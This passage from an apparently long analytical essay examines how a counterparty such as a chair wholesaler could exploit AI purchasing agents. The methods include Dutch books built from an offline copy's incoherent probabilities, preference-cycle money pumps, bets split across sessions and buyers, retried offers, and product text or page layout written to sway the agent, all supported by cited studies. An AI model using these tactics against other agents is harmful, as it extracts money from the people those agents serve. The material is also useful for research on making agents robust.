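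An older open-weight model had the lowest figure, even though the list included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, so differences in reasoning may account for part of the ranking. They chose GPT-OSS-120B for their follow-up experiments because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials, so the follow-up results may not hold for the other fourteen models.

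Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit varied between stock-days. It was at least 0.001 per unit staked on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding can't explain profits this large, because it can create a profit of at most 0.00005 when answers have four decimal places.

Random variation explains little of it either. When GPT-OSS-120B answered every question five times, 95% of the answers were identical across all five passes. Averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book reduced the profit only modestly. An exploiter can therefore usually get the copy's price from a single query, because the next query would return the same one. Repeatable answers can still be inconsistent with one another, as when a model gives 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 every time.

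### Remarks that should not matter

The model gives the same price only if the prompt stays the same. In one follow-up experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". Most of the seven notes significantly increased the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B's answers, by up to an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from the optimistic note and from one in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%.

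Some of these notes might be evidence about the share, since an optimistic investor may know something. But each note appeared in all 14 queries, so a model that treated it as evidence should have changed all its answers consistently. If the model raised the probability of a gain, it should have lowered the probability of a loss by the same amount.

A note could cause the problem by pulling every answer towards the same number. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event a probability of 0.30 and its opposite 0.70. If the guess of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the answers become 0.34 and 0.70. They add up to 1.04, so an exploiter who sells both bets makes 0.02 per unit staked. The study doesn't test this explanation, but the 70% in the phone-battery note had an effect even though it was unrelated to the share.

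Giving the model relevant information didn't reliably make its answers more coherent. Adding a count of how often past returns had fallen in each band did, but telling the model to do the counting itself and then apply its judgement made the answers much less coherent. Naming the company made them a little less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company made them a lot less coherent.

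A live agent's prompt is full of names, headlines and remarks, so its prices may well be less coherent than those of a copy that answered bare questions. This doesn't necessarily help the wholesaler, because building a Dutch book requires knowing which prices are too high and which are too low, and the map contains the copy's prices. If the live agent's prompt has moved them, the wholesaler may buy a bet that has become expensive and sell one that has become cheap.

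### Separate and joint questioning

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two shares at once, including the chance that both would land in particular bands on the same day. Adding these combined events to the separate ones raised an exploiter's mean profit by 0.0024 per unit staked, more than the whole profit in the original experiment.

A longer list of prices gives more opportunities for error, so another comparison used eight events in every list. Some lists contained a total and all its parts, for example the chance that share A would fall sharply and the chance of that happening together with each of the four possible bands for share B. Other lists had the same number of combined events but never all the parts of one total. The complete lists gave a mean profit about 0.001 higher for two shares, and about 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days. A wholesaler looking for inconsistencies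 should therefore ask for the price of a late delivery, then for the prices of a late delivery by each possible courier, and check that these add up to the first price.

The most important result for live trades came from changing the number of questions in each query. When a single query listed all 14 events for one share, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also made the answers more coherent, but asking about two less closely related events together made them less coherent. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the logical connection between the questions, not just from having more text in the prompt.

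Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference when questions came one after another. They asked three models about future events such as elections and share prices, either giving each question its own chat or asking related questions in the same chat, with earlier questions and answers still visible. With separate chats, the models broke the rule under test in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, violations fell to 3 of the 30 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 for Gemma-4-31B, and they also fell markedly for Qwen-2.5-32B.

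These two experiments suggest that a Dutch book built from separate sessions with a copy may fail when the live agent sees the bets together. It could still work if the exploiter spreads the bets over separate sessions. This is an inference, because neither study involved actual bets. Andrews and Sarkar describe their profits as a measure of incoherence rather than as financial returns.

Suppose that, in separate sessions, the copy gave the share example's prices for a small fall, a small rise and the combination. If an exploiter puts all three bets in one offer, the agent may notice that the first two prices should add up to the third. Offering the bets one at a time in the same conversation may not help the exploiter much, since the agent can still read its earlier prices. The wholesaler can easily check for this effect by offering its copy the bets together and then in separate sessions.

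An exploiter can also place the bets with different agents. Many buyers may use the same model, and one buyer's agent can't see another's conversations. The wholesaler could sell one buyer cover against a late delivery by a particular ship, and sell another buyer a bet that the same ship will be on time. If the two prices add up to more than the payout, the wholesaler profits whatever happens. Neither agent could detect the problem from its own records, because the inconsistency is between the two buyers' prices and neither buyer holds a set of bets that is certain to lose. For a related reason, Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions so that their setup would resemble a service that receives questions from many unconnected users.

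### Events and their descriptions

De Finetti's theorem assumes that an event has the same price however it is described. Filbry and colleagues tested this assumption with ten pairs of questions, each pair meant to describe the same event in different words. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures" in the same period. An exploiter could buy a bet that pays $100 under the first description for $3 and sell one under the second for $10, keeping $7 whatever happens. Gemma gave 20% and 10% for the same two questions, reversing the order of the prices. An exploiter who relied on one model's answers to trade with the other would therefore have traded in the wrong direction.

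Ten more scenarios paired an event with its negation. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. The last ten scenarios used rising thresholds. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

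The violation rates probably exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so even two answers to the same question could have failed their test. Each threshold scenario involved six probabilities, and a single reversal among the 15 pairs counted as a violation. Some of the paired descriptions also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first description was about whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the second was about whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The large gaps, such as 35% and 88%, are more convincing than the rates.

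*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measured the profit available from such differences in four small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models assessed simple claims about invented objects and real facts, such as which of two mountains is higher. One format asked for yes or no in Russian and another for true or false in English. Within one format, the answers were nearly coherent by the main measure, with a median profit of at most 0.024 per unit staked. Across the two formats, the mean profit from pricing the same claim twice was between 0.02 and 0.15. This profit is half the difference between the two prices, so the prices for the same claim differed by 4 to 30 percentage points on average.

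Dragonevskiy found the difference between formats after the planned analysis had shown little incoherence, so it is weaker evidence than a result predicted in advance. The low incoherence within each format is also partly misleading, because the two larger Qwen models answered almost everything with near-total confidence, which can make a model look coherent even if it doesn't weigh the evidence. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but the median guaranteed profit from betting against it on claims about mountains and rivers was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Its answers were inconsistent on the subjects where its knowledge was weakest, so a wholesaler trying to exploit an agent would do better to look for inconsistent prices on an unfamiliar courier than on a famous one.

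Dragonevskiy also gives a reason why better text prediction alone wouldn't remove these differences. Imagine that half of the texts in a model's training data say that one mountain is higher than another and half deny it, and that 70% of those who say so write formally, compared with 30% of those who deny it. A model that predicts text perfectly would give the claim a 70% chance after a formal question and a 30% chance after an informal one. Both figures correctly predict what such writers say, but an exploiter could buy the bet from the model for $30 by asking informally, sell it back for $70 by asking formally, and keep $40. The case is simplified, and companies train their models further after the text-prediction stage, but it shows that an inconsistency can come from the training goal rather than a lack of ability.

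### Bets before and after news

An exploiter can also guarantee a profit by combining bets made at different times. Suppose the copy gives a 50% chance of a strike at the port and an 80% chance that the chairs will be late if there is one. A fresh copy, told that the strike has begun, puts the chance of a late delivery at only 60%. If the agent would trade at prices that match these probabilities, the wholesaler first sells it $100 of late-delivery cover for $80, to be refunded if there is no strike. The wholesaler also pays the agent $10 for a bet that returns $20 if there is no strike. These trades earn the wholesaler $10 whether or not the strike happens. If it does, the wholesaler buys back the cover for $60, making $20 on the cover and losing $10 on the other bet. If it doesn't, the wholesaler refunds the $80 and makes $10 on the other bet.

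Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book. The agent broke the rule that its probabilities after some news should equal the ones it previously gave on the assumption of that news. Rabinowicz describes this rule as more controversial than the ordinary rules of probability. The exploiter has to know the second price before making the first trade. Human buyers can't easily show how they would react to news that hasn't arrived, but an offline copy can, because the wholesaler can tell it that the strike has started.

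Filbry and colleagues tested how well models revise their probabilities in a version of Twenty Questions about animals. They calculated what a model's probabilities should have been after each answer, given its own estimates of how likely that answer was for each animal. With reasoning off, all five models soon departed from the calculated probabilities. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it did much better, and Gemma-4-31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A wholesaler that questions its copy with reasoning off could therefore find opportunities for guaranteed profit that don't exist when the agent reasons before it trades.

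### Stated probabilities as prices

All these calculations assume that the model would both buy and sell a bet at the price its stated probability implies. But a model that puts the chance of a late delivery at 30% may not pay $30 for $100 of cover. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated in diagnosis problems with the actions they took. According to Andrews, they found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the choices. The wholesaler should therefore ask its copy to accept or refuse specific bets, rather than rely on forecasts the copy gives when nobody mentions a trade.

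An agent could also protect itself with a margin, buying a $1 bet only at one cent below its stated probability and selling only at one cent above. This would reduce the exploiter's guaranteed profit by exactly one cent per dollar staked. That reduction is five times the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B, and it would leave a Dutch book against that model on only about 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 would still lose about 19 cents per dollar staked on average.

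### Repairing the prices

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) studied how to exploit incoherent models and how to repair them. Andrews reports that they found Dutch books could directly exploit the models' inconsistent probabilities, and money pumps could exploit their cyclical preferences. Their repair method adjusts the model's outputs without retraining it.

One method of this kind replaces a set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set. For example, Gemini's probabilities were 35% for a blockade of Taiwan and 88% for no blockade. These add up to 123%, so the method subtracts 11.5 points from each, giving 23.5% and 76.5%. The new pair has a lower total squared error whether or not the blockade happens. The same is true for any incoherent set, because every possible outcome corresponds to a coherent set in which each event has a probability of 0 or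 1, and moving to the nearest coherent set brings the probabilities closer to all of these.

A lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct answers. Dragonevskiy applied a repair of this type to the smallest Qwen model. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that asked about the same claim in different ways, because averaging a good answer with a bad one can make the good one wrong.

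Dragonevskiy also tried training the model to be coherent, by penalising it for the profit a bettor could make from its answers. In the first attempt, half of the runs lost factual accuracy, and some models gave every claim a probability of about 50%, which is coherent but useless. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities on known facts mostly fixed this. The median profit from a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.0015. The mean profit across formats fell from 0.097 to 0.041, which means that the two prices for the same claim still differed by about 8 points on average. Training a larger model with the same settings was less reliable, and one of four runs again lost accuracy.

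Repairing the outputs requires seeing the related prices together and recognising that they are related. The record of past deals, which would help an agent notice losing trades spread over several sessions, would also help here if the operator added quotes and open bets to it. Separate sessions would then be more like the single chats in which Filbry and colleagues found few violations. But an exploiter could still trade on the difference between the prices quoted by two operators' agents, because neither operator can see the other's record.

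## What an inaccurate map costs the exploiter

If the agent refuses a standalone offer that the map predicted it would accept, the wholesaler loses a sale but keeps its chairs. A refusal halfway through a money pump costs more, because the wholesaler has already given something up. The fees it collects when the agent trades as predicted have to cover these losses. A small model, with illustrative rather than experimental numbers, shows how large the losses can be before the scheme becomes unprofitable.

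### A cycle of three swaps

According to the map, the agent prefers a mesh chair to a leather one, leather to fabric, and fabric to mesh. The agent owns a mesh chair, and the wholesaler has a new leather chair and a new fabric one. The wholesaler offers fabric for mesh, then leather for fabric, then mesh for leather, and charges a fee f each time. If the agent accepts all three offers, it gets its own chair back and has paid 3f.

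Suppose each recorded preference holds in the live trade with probability q = 0.8, independently of the others, and the wholesaler gives up at the first refusal. The agent accepts the first swap 80% of the time, the first two 64%, and all three 51.2%. The expected fees are (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512)f, or 1.952f.

In this model, the wholesaler loses nothing if the agent refuses the first swap. If the agent refuses the second or third, the wholesaler is stranded with the agent's old mesh chair in place of one of its own new chairs. This happens in 28.8% of attempts. If being stranded costs L, the scheme breaks even when 0.288L = 1.952f, so L can be at most about 6.8f, or about $136 with a $20 fee. If a new chair is worth $300 to the wholesaler and the used one $150, L is $150 and the wholesaler loses about $4 per attempt on average, even though it completes the cycle in most attempts.

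In general, the break-even loss is f(1 + q + q²)/(1 − q²), which rises steeply as the map becomes more accurate:

| Chance that each preference holds | Cycle completes | Expected fees | Stranded | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.88f | 37.5% | 2.3f |
| 60% | 21.6% | 1.18f | 38.4% | 3.1f |
| 80% | 51.2% | 1.95f | 28.8% | 6.8f |
| 90% | 72.9% | 2.44f | 17.1% | 14.3f |
| 95% | 85.7% | 2.71f | 9.3% | 29.3f |

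Repeating the cycle until the agent refuses doesn't change the break-even loss, because it raises the expected fees and the expected cost of being stranded by the same factor, roughly two at q = 0.8. The wholesaler's stock affects the break-even loss more. If the wholesaler bought the two new chairs only for this scheme, and a refusal of the first swap also costs it L, it loses L in 48.8% of attempts and the break-even loss falls to 4f.

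The starting point also matters when some preferences are more dependable than others. Suppose two of the three hold 95% of the time and the third only 60%. The cycle completes 54% of the time wherever it starts. But the wholesaler is stranded 41% of the time if the doubtful swap comes last, compared with 6% if it comes first, when a refusal costs the wholesaler nothing. The wholesaler can't choose which chair an agent already owns, so it would have to look for customers whose chair puts the doubtful swap first. If the agent has one ordering per frame, the exploiter would want to begin with a preference that changes with the frame.

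### Preferences that hold or fail together

Independence is a reasonable assumption if each swap happens in its own session with its own prompt, but in a single session, all three offers share a system prompt, a task and a budget. Suppose this shared frame makes all three preferences hold in 80% of sessions and all three fail in the rest. Expected fees rise to 2.4f, and the wholesaler is never stranded, because an agent that accepts the first swap accepts the other two.

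The opposite pattern is also possible. If each preference fails in 20% of sessions but no two fail in the same one, at least one fails in 60% of sessions. All of these patterns give the same accuracy for single preferences:

| How the preferences fail | Cycle completes | Expected fees | Stranded | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in one session | 40% | 1.8f | 40% | 4.5f |
| Independently | 51.2% | 1.95f | 28.8% | 6.8f |
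| All together | 80% | 2.4f | 0% | No limit |

A map that records how often each preference holds therefore leaves out how often all three hold at once, which the exploiter needs to know.

Salant and Rubinstein's choosers have a coherent ordering within each frame, so at most two of the three preferences can hold in any one frame. On average, the preferences hold in at most two-thirds of frames, so they can't each hold in 80%. If each swap comes under a separate, randomly drawn frame and each preference holds two-thirds of the time, the break-even loss is 3.8f. If one frame governs the whole session, the cycle can't finish. In that case, if exactly one preference fails and it is equally likely to be any of the three, the wholesaler collects f on average, is stranded two-thirds of the time, and breaks even only if L is at most 1.5f. A shared frame helps the exploiter only if the agent's preferences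 are cyclic within that frame, but an exploiter who could set a different frame for each offer wouldn't need such a cycle.

### Retries

An exploiter may be able to repeat a refused offer. Suppose refusals are free, each retry uses a new frame, and the wholesaler makes up to three attempts at each swap. The agent refuses all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so each swap succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole cycle 97.6% of the time. The wholesaler is stranded in only 1.6% of cycles, so it can tolerate a loss of almost 190f when that happens. On these assumptions it hardly needs a map. Even if the agent accepted each swap only 30% of the time, ten attempts per swap would complete the cycle 92% of the time.

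However, retrying may not change the frame. The wholesaler can reword its offer, but the agent is usually still doing the same job for the same operator. Trhlik and colleagues describe the effects of deployment context as "structured, not stochastic". All five of their models shifted towards the Global South when writing a vlog script, and comparisons that involved the Reddit task showed 39% larger changes in rank than the others. If the task caused the refusal, the agent will probably refuse the next offer for the same reason.

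Suppose the agent's task rules out a particular swap 10% of the time, however often the wholesaler offers it. The rest of the time, the agent refuses one attempt in nine, for reasons that change between attempts. A single offer still succeeds 80% of the time. With three attempts per swap, the cycle completes 72.6% of the time, and unlimited attempts would raise this only to 72.9%. If every refusal is due to the task, retrying doesn't help at all.

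Refusals can also hurt the exploiter by drawing attention to its offers. Within a session, the agent can read its earlier refusal and may reason about why the wholesaler keeps asking. Across sessions, the operator may see the repeated offers in its records. But a wholesaler stranded with a $150 loss could improve its offer by waiving the fee for the last swap, or even by paying the agent up to $150 to accept it. If the agent would accept a small payment, being stranded costs the wholesaler much less than the resale value of the chairs suggests.

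### Price errors in a Dutch book

In a Dutch book, the map can be wrong even if the agent accepts every trade, because the agent may quote different prices. In the share-price example from Andrews and Sarkar, the exploiter bought bets on a small fall at 0.4000 and a small rise at 0.3833, sold the combined bet at 0.8167, and gained 0.011 per unit staked. If the live prices are each 0.02 worse for the exploiter, at 0.4200, 0.4033 and 0.7967, the same bets lose 0.009 per unit staked, whatever happens to the share price.

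Changing every price by some amount changes the profit per unit staked by at most that amount. A Dutch book's guaranteed profit is therefore also its margin for error. A book that guarantees 0.011 is safe as long as every live price is within 1.1 percentage points of the map. The average margin is 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. An exploiter with a rough map should therefore look for very incoherent agents.

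Errors in the same direction partly cancel. If the live prompt raises all three prices by 0.02, the exploiter pays 0.04 more for the bets it buys and receives 0.02 more for the one it sells, so it still gains about 0.004 per unit staked. If all three prices fall by 0.02, the gain rises to about 0.018. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 leave the average gain at 0.011, but the profit is no longer guaranteed. If the errors are normally distributed, the exploiter loses money about 17% of the time.

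That average applies if the exploiter chose the bets before looking at the prices. In practice, it searches the map for the most profitable combination, and the search favours prices that happened to be unusually high or low under the copy's prompt. Those prices are likely to be less extreme under another prompt, so the live profit will tend to be lower than the recorded profit.

### All the prices first, or one bet at a time

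An exploiter that gets firm quotes for all three bets before placing any of them loses only time if the map is wrong. It adds up the live prices, finds that the first two total 0.8233 and the third is 0.7967, and places no bets. It could also calculate a new Dutch book from the live quotes. It would then use the map only to choose which events to ask about, so small errors in the map would hardly matter.

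But in the experiments on joint questioning, asking for related prices together made models nearly coherent. The exploiter would therefore need quotes from separate sessions, and all of them would have to stay valid until it had collected the last one. An operator can prevent this by letting every quote expire when its session ends.

Otherwise the exploiter has to commit to one bet at a time. Suppose it buys a $100 bet on a small fall for $40, then finds that the live price of the second bet is $45 instead of the $38.33 on the map. If it can still sell the combined bet for $81.67, it can complete the set and accept a certain loss of $3.33. Or it can stop and keep the first bet as an ordinary gamble. If the chance of a small fall is really 35%, that bet loses $5 on average, and if it is 45%, it gains $5. An exploiter that can't forecast share prices doesn't know which estimate is closer to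 the truth, and it may lose the whole $40.

Money pumps have no equally convenient safeguard. The wholesaler could make each swap conditional on the other two to avoid getting stuck partway through, but the agent would then read a single contract to pay 3f for its own chair.

### What poker programs lost against the wrong opponent

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured what happens when a poker program exploits an opponent it has misjudged. They used two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded a program's decisions, typically over 5 million hands, built a model of it, and calculated the best response, which is the strategy that would win the most against that model. They did this for seven programs, then played each strategy against its target, against the other six programs, and against a near-equilibrium strategy, which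 is designed to be hard to beat and uses no model of its opponent.

They also tested a hedged version, which they call a restricted Nash response. This is a best response to an opponent that follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. At p = 1 the player trusts the model completely, and at p = 0 it plays an equilibrium strategy. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand for four of the seven targets. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

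| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, average | Hedged, against target | Hedged, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. A60 is even easier to exploit, yet it beat every best response built for another program. The near-equilibrium strategy, which uses no model, averaged 56. The hedged strategies did about as well overall and won more against their intended target.

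The closest comparison to an offline copy and a deployed agent is a pair of programs, S1239 and S1399, that differ only in how long the calculation behind them ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239 itself. With hedging, the difference was only 6. Using a slightly wrong model was therefore less profitable but still profitable, though a wrong prompt may change an agent's choices more than a longer calculation changed these programs.

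The wholesaler can hedge its three-swap plan in a similar way. Suppose it gives its estimate of q = 0.8 a 75% chance of being right, and otherwise assumes the worst case, where the agent accepts the first swap and refuses the second. The break-even loss then falls from 6.8f to 3.7f. The worst-case assumption is pessimistic, because a purchasing agent isn't trying to leave the wholesaler with a used chair.

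How much hedging helps depends on the game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports one case in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, where setting p to 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exposure to a skilled opponent. The trade-off is much worse in matching pennies, where one player wins a unit if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. Suppose you win when the coins match, and you expect heads, so you play heads with probability (1 + λ)/2. If you are right, you win λ on average, 1 − λ less than you could have won. If the other player shows tails, you lose λ on average when you could have won 1, a shortfall of 1 + λ. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can do better in this game.

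### Limiting the loss

Li and Huang limit losses without relying on the opponent model. Before their program uses a strategy, it calculates how much the strategy would lose to the best possible opponent, and rejects it if that loss exceeds a fixed budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but the expected loss stays within the budget. None of the 36,000 hands they audited broke this limit. The wholesaler can easily do the same check. One attempt at the cycle can lose at most L − f, so with L at $150 and a fee of $20, the wholesaler should begin only if it can afford to lose $130.

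Another approach is to risk only what the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes their method as keeping an account of "gifts", the opponent's mistakes. A player can then exploit the opponent while still expecting at least the value of the game, the amount that equilibrium play guarantees. An earlier paper had conjectured that this was impossible. For the wholesaler, a gift might be the $200 that an agent overpays in ordinary sales. The wholesaler could then try the $130 gamble and still be ahead if it failed.

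An exploiter can also test the map on the live agent, provided the test is cheap. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), every trial move has to respect the same limit on losses as the rest of the player's strategy. A wholesaler that hopes to run the cycle on forty chairs could try it on one first. It would learn what will happen with the other 39 if a shared frame makes the preferences hold or fail together, but very little if they fail independently at each swap.

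These methods come from contests with a winner and a loser, but an ordinary sale can benefit both sides. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes extending them to games with shared gains and several players, where each opponent follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. For a wholesaler, equilibrium play corresponds to selling chairs at a posted price. A money pump has to earn more than those sales would, by enough to cover the value of a customer who may leave after discovering it.

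### Errors that more questioning can and cannot fix

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives two reasons why a model of an opponent may be wrong. The opponent may have played misleadingly at first to set a trap, and a small sample of its play may be unrepresentative. An offline copy reduces both problems, because the operator usually doesn't know that anybody is questioning the copy, and the wholesaler can collect as large a sample as it likes. The main remaining source of error is the difference in context between the offline questions and the live trades.

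The exploiter's success also depends on which situations it observes. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) built models of a poker program from a million games it played against itself, and these models were useless for exploiting it. The program never entered some situations by choice, so the models contained only a default guess about what it would do there. Models built from games against Probe, a simple program that never folds and calls or raises at random, worked much better because Probe forced the target into those situations. A purchasing agent would rarely end up holding a fabric chair after just paying to swap a mesh one for it, but it is in that position when the wholesaler makes its second offer. The wholesaler should question its copy about every stage of the cycle, with the earlier swaps included in the conversation.

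Johanson and Bowling also found that restricted Nash responses could overfit. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, trusting the model more made the strategy easier to exploit and worse against the real opponent. To remedy this, they set a separate level of trust for each decision, based on how much evidence supports the model there. For a preference map, this means trusting a preference that held under twenty different prompts more than one that held a thousand times under the same prompt.

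### Carrying a measured rate to a new setting

How to use a result from one setting in another is a general problem in science. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call it transportability and work out when such a transfer is justified. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect there will differ. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, researchers can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution:

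P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and z is the age group. The sum is over all age groups, do(x) means that somebody sets x deliberately, and the asterisk marks New York.

For the wholesaler, x is an offer, y is acceptance and z is the agent's task. Suppose the copy accepts each swap 90% of the time when told to restock an office and 50% of the time when told to cut costs. If the wholesaler tests both tasks equally often, it records an acceptance rate of 70%. But if 80% of live agents are cutting costs and the rest are restocking, the formula gives a rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%.

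The formula predicts the chance that an agent accepts a single swap. A complete cycle takes three swaps, and an agent normally keeps the same task throughout a session. If acceptances are independent within a task, the chance of a complete cycle is 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.5³, or 24.6%. Cubing 58% gives only 19.5% because it ignores the shared task, and cubing the original 70% would have given 34.3%.

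This case is unusually favourable in one respect, because the copy and the agent are the same model. Given the same complete prompt and settings, they choose with the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. People in two cities, by contrast, can differ in countless ways. Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams of cause and effect and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. If every mechanism might differ, the first study doesn't help predict the second. Here, only the prompts need a mark, unless the operator has trained the model further or the provider has changed it.

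Pearl and Bareinboim assume that researchers can observe the new population, but the wholesaler can't observe P*(z), the distribution of tasks among live agents. It might try to infer those tasks from something visible, such as the formality of agents' messages. In a second example from their paper, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and skills differ between the cities. If the cities have the same age distribution but teach language differently, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, it needs adjusting. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the language data alone. Formal messages could likewise mean that more agents are cutting costs, or only that their operators prefer a formal style.

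The offer itself may also change z. A high fee may lead the agent to look up rival prices, and an agent that has done so is more likely to refuse. The wholesaler would then need to know how often live agents search after receiving that offer. It can't use the rate from its own tests, because a copy without a search tool can't look up rival prices.

### Holding out whole contexts

Researchers usually test a fitted map on pairs of options held out from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman required at least 85% accuracy on such a test before they used their fitted utilities, and all 28 of their fits passed. This shows that a map can predict new choices in a familiar context, but an exploiter needs to predict choices in an unfamiliar one.

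To test transfer, the wholesaler can hold out whole contexts. It writes twenty realistic purchasing prompts with different tasks, budgets, reviews and instructions, and questions the copy under each. It then fits the map to the answers from nineteen prompts, predicts the choices under the twentieth, and repeats this until each prompt has been left out once. Prompts that share a template should count as one context, or the held-out choices will be too easy to predict. The wholesaler should also ask each held-out question twice to measure the random variation in the copy's answers, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

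The wholesaler should test complete schemes as well as single preferences. It can search for a promising cycle or Dutch book using only the nineteen prompts, then check under the twentieth whether all three swaps succeed or the bets still guarantee a profit. This measures how often all the preferences in a scheme hold at once, and it exposes profits that appeared only because the search selected favorable errors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling ran this kind of test when they played their poker strategies against two programs they had not used to build those strategies. A program that switched between best responses did worse than the near-equilibrium strategy against these opponents, while one that switched between hedged responses did better.

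Trhlik and colleagues have published their data, so anybody can try the method by fitting a map to four of their tasks and predicting the fifth. But five contexts are very few, and the sample size is the number of contexts, however many answers the copy gives in each. If a preference holds in 8 of 10 held-out contexts, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 49% to 94%. In the model with independent failures, the break-even loss could then be anywhere from 2.3f to 26f. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 4.5f to 10.5f, but only if the hundred contexts resemble the ones in which live agents work.

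## When the counterparty writes part of what the agent reads

The wholesaler writes some of the live transaction's frame itself and has to guess the rest. Its product descriptions, website layout and negotiation messages all enter the agent's prompt, alongside instructions and reviews that it can't see. If wording and layout affect what the agent buys, the wholesaler can choose whatever favours its own chairs, using the same framing effects that made its map unreliable.

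A wholesaler that writes part of the prompt can also make do with a less accurate offline copy. Suppose the agent's score for buying the wholesaler's chair exceeds its score for buying a rival's by v + h + w, where v comes from the chairs, h from the parts of the prompt that the wholesaler can't see, and w from the wholesaler's own text. Under the copy's prompt, v + h is 0.5, so with w at 0 and a temperature of 1, the copy buys the chair 62% of the time. A new description that raises w to 1 increases the rate to 82%. Under the live prompt, v + h is −1, and the same description increases the rate from 27% to 50%. The copy greatly overestimates how often the agent buys the chair, but it still correctly shows which description sells more.

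This works only if w is about the same in both prompts. If the live prompt includes an instruction to distrust sales talk, a description that worked on the copy may have no effect on the agent or even deter it.

### Position and badges in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight Amazon products from one category in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, from staplers to washing machines. On every page they shuffled the products, assigned badges at random, and randomly altered the prices, ratings and review counts.

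They analysed the purchases with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice among several options. It gives each product a score and turns the eight scores into probabilities with the formula that a language model uses for tokens at a temperature of 1. The score is the sum of a constant for the product and separate contributions from its position, its badges, its rating, and the logarithms of its price and number of reviews. Products got their positions and badges at random, so the estimates for these features reflect their own effects rather than the quality of the products that usually have them.

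All three models favoured the top row, but in different columns. If the eight products were identical, an agent with no position effect would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The fitted estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37% of the time, Claude 12% and Gemini 13%. Claude would most often choose the second product in the top row (27%), and Gemini the third (20%). A wholesaler that arranged its page for one model could easily put its most profitable chair where another model is less likely to choose it.

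The model also converts each feature into money. If a feature contributes β, and γ measures how strongly the agent dislikes higher prices, the seller can multiply the price by exp(β/γ) without losing sales:

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
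| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

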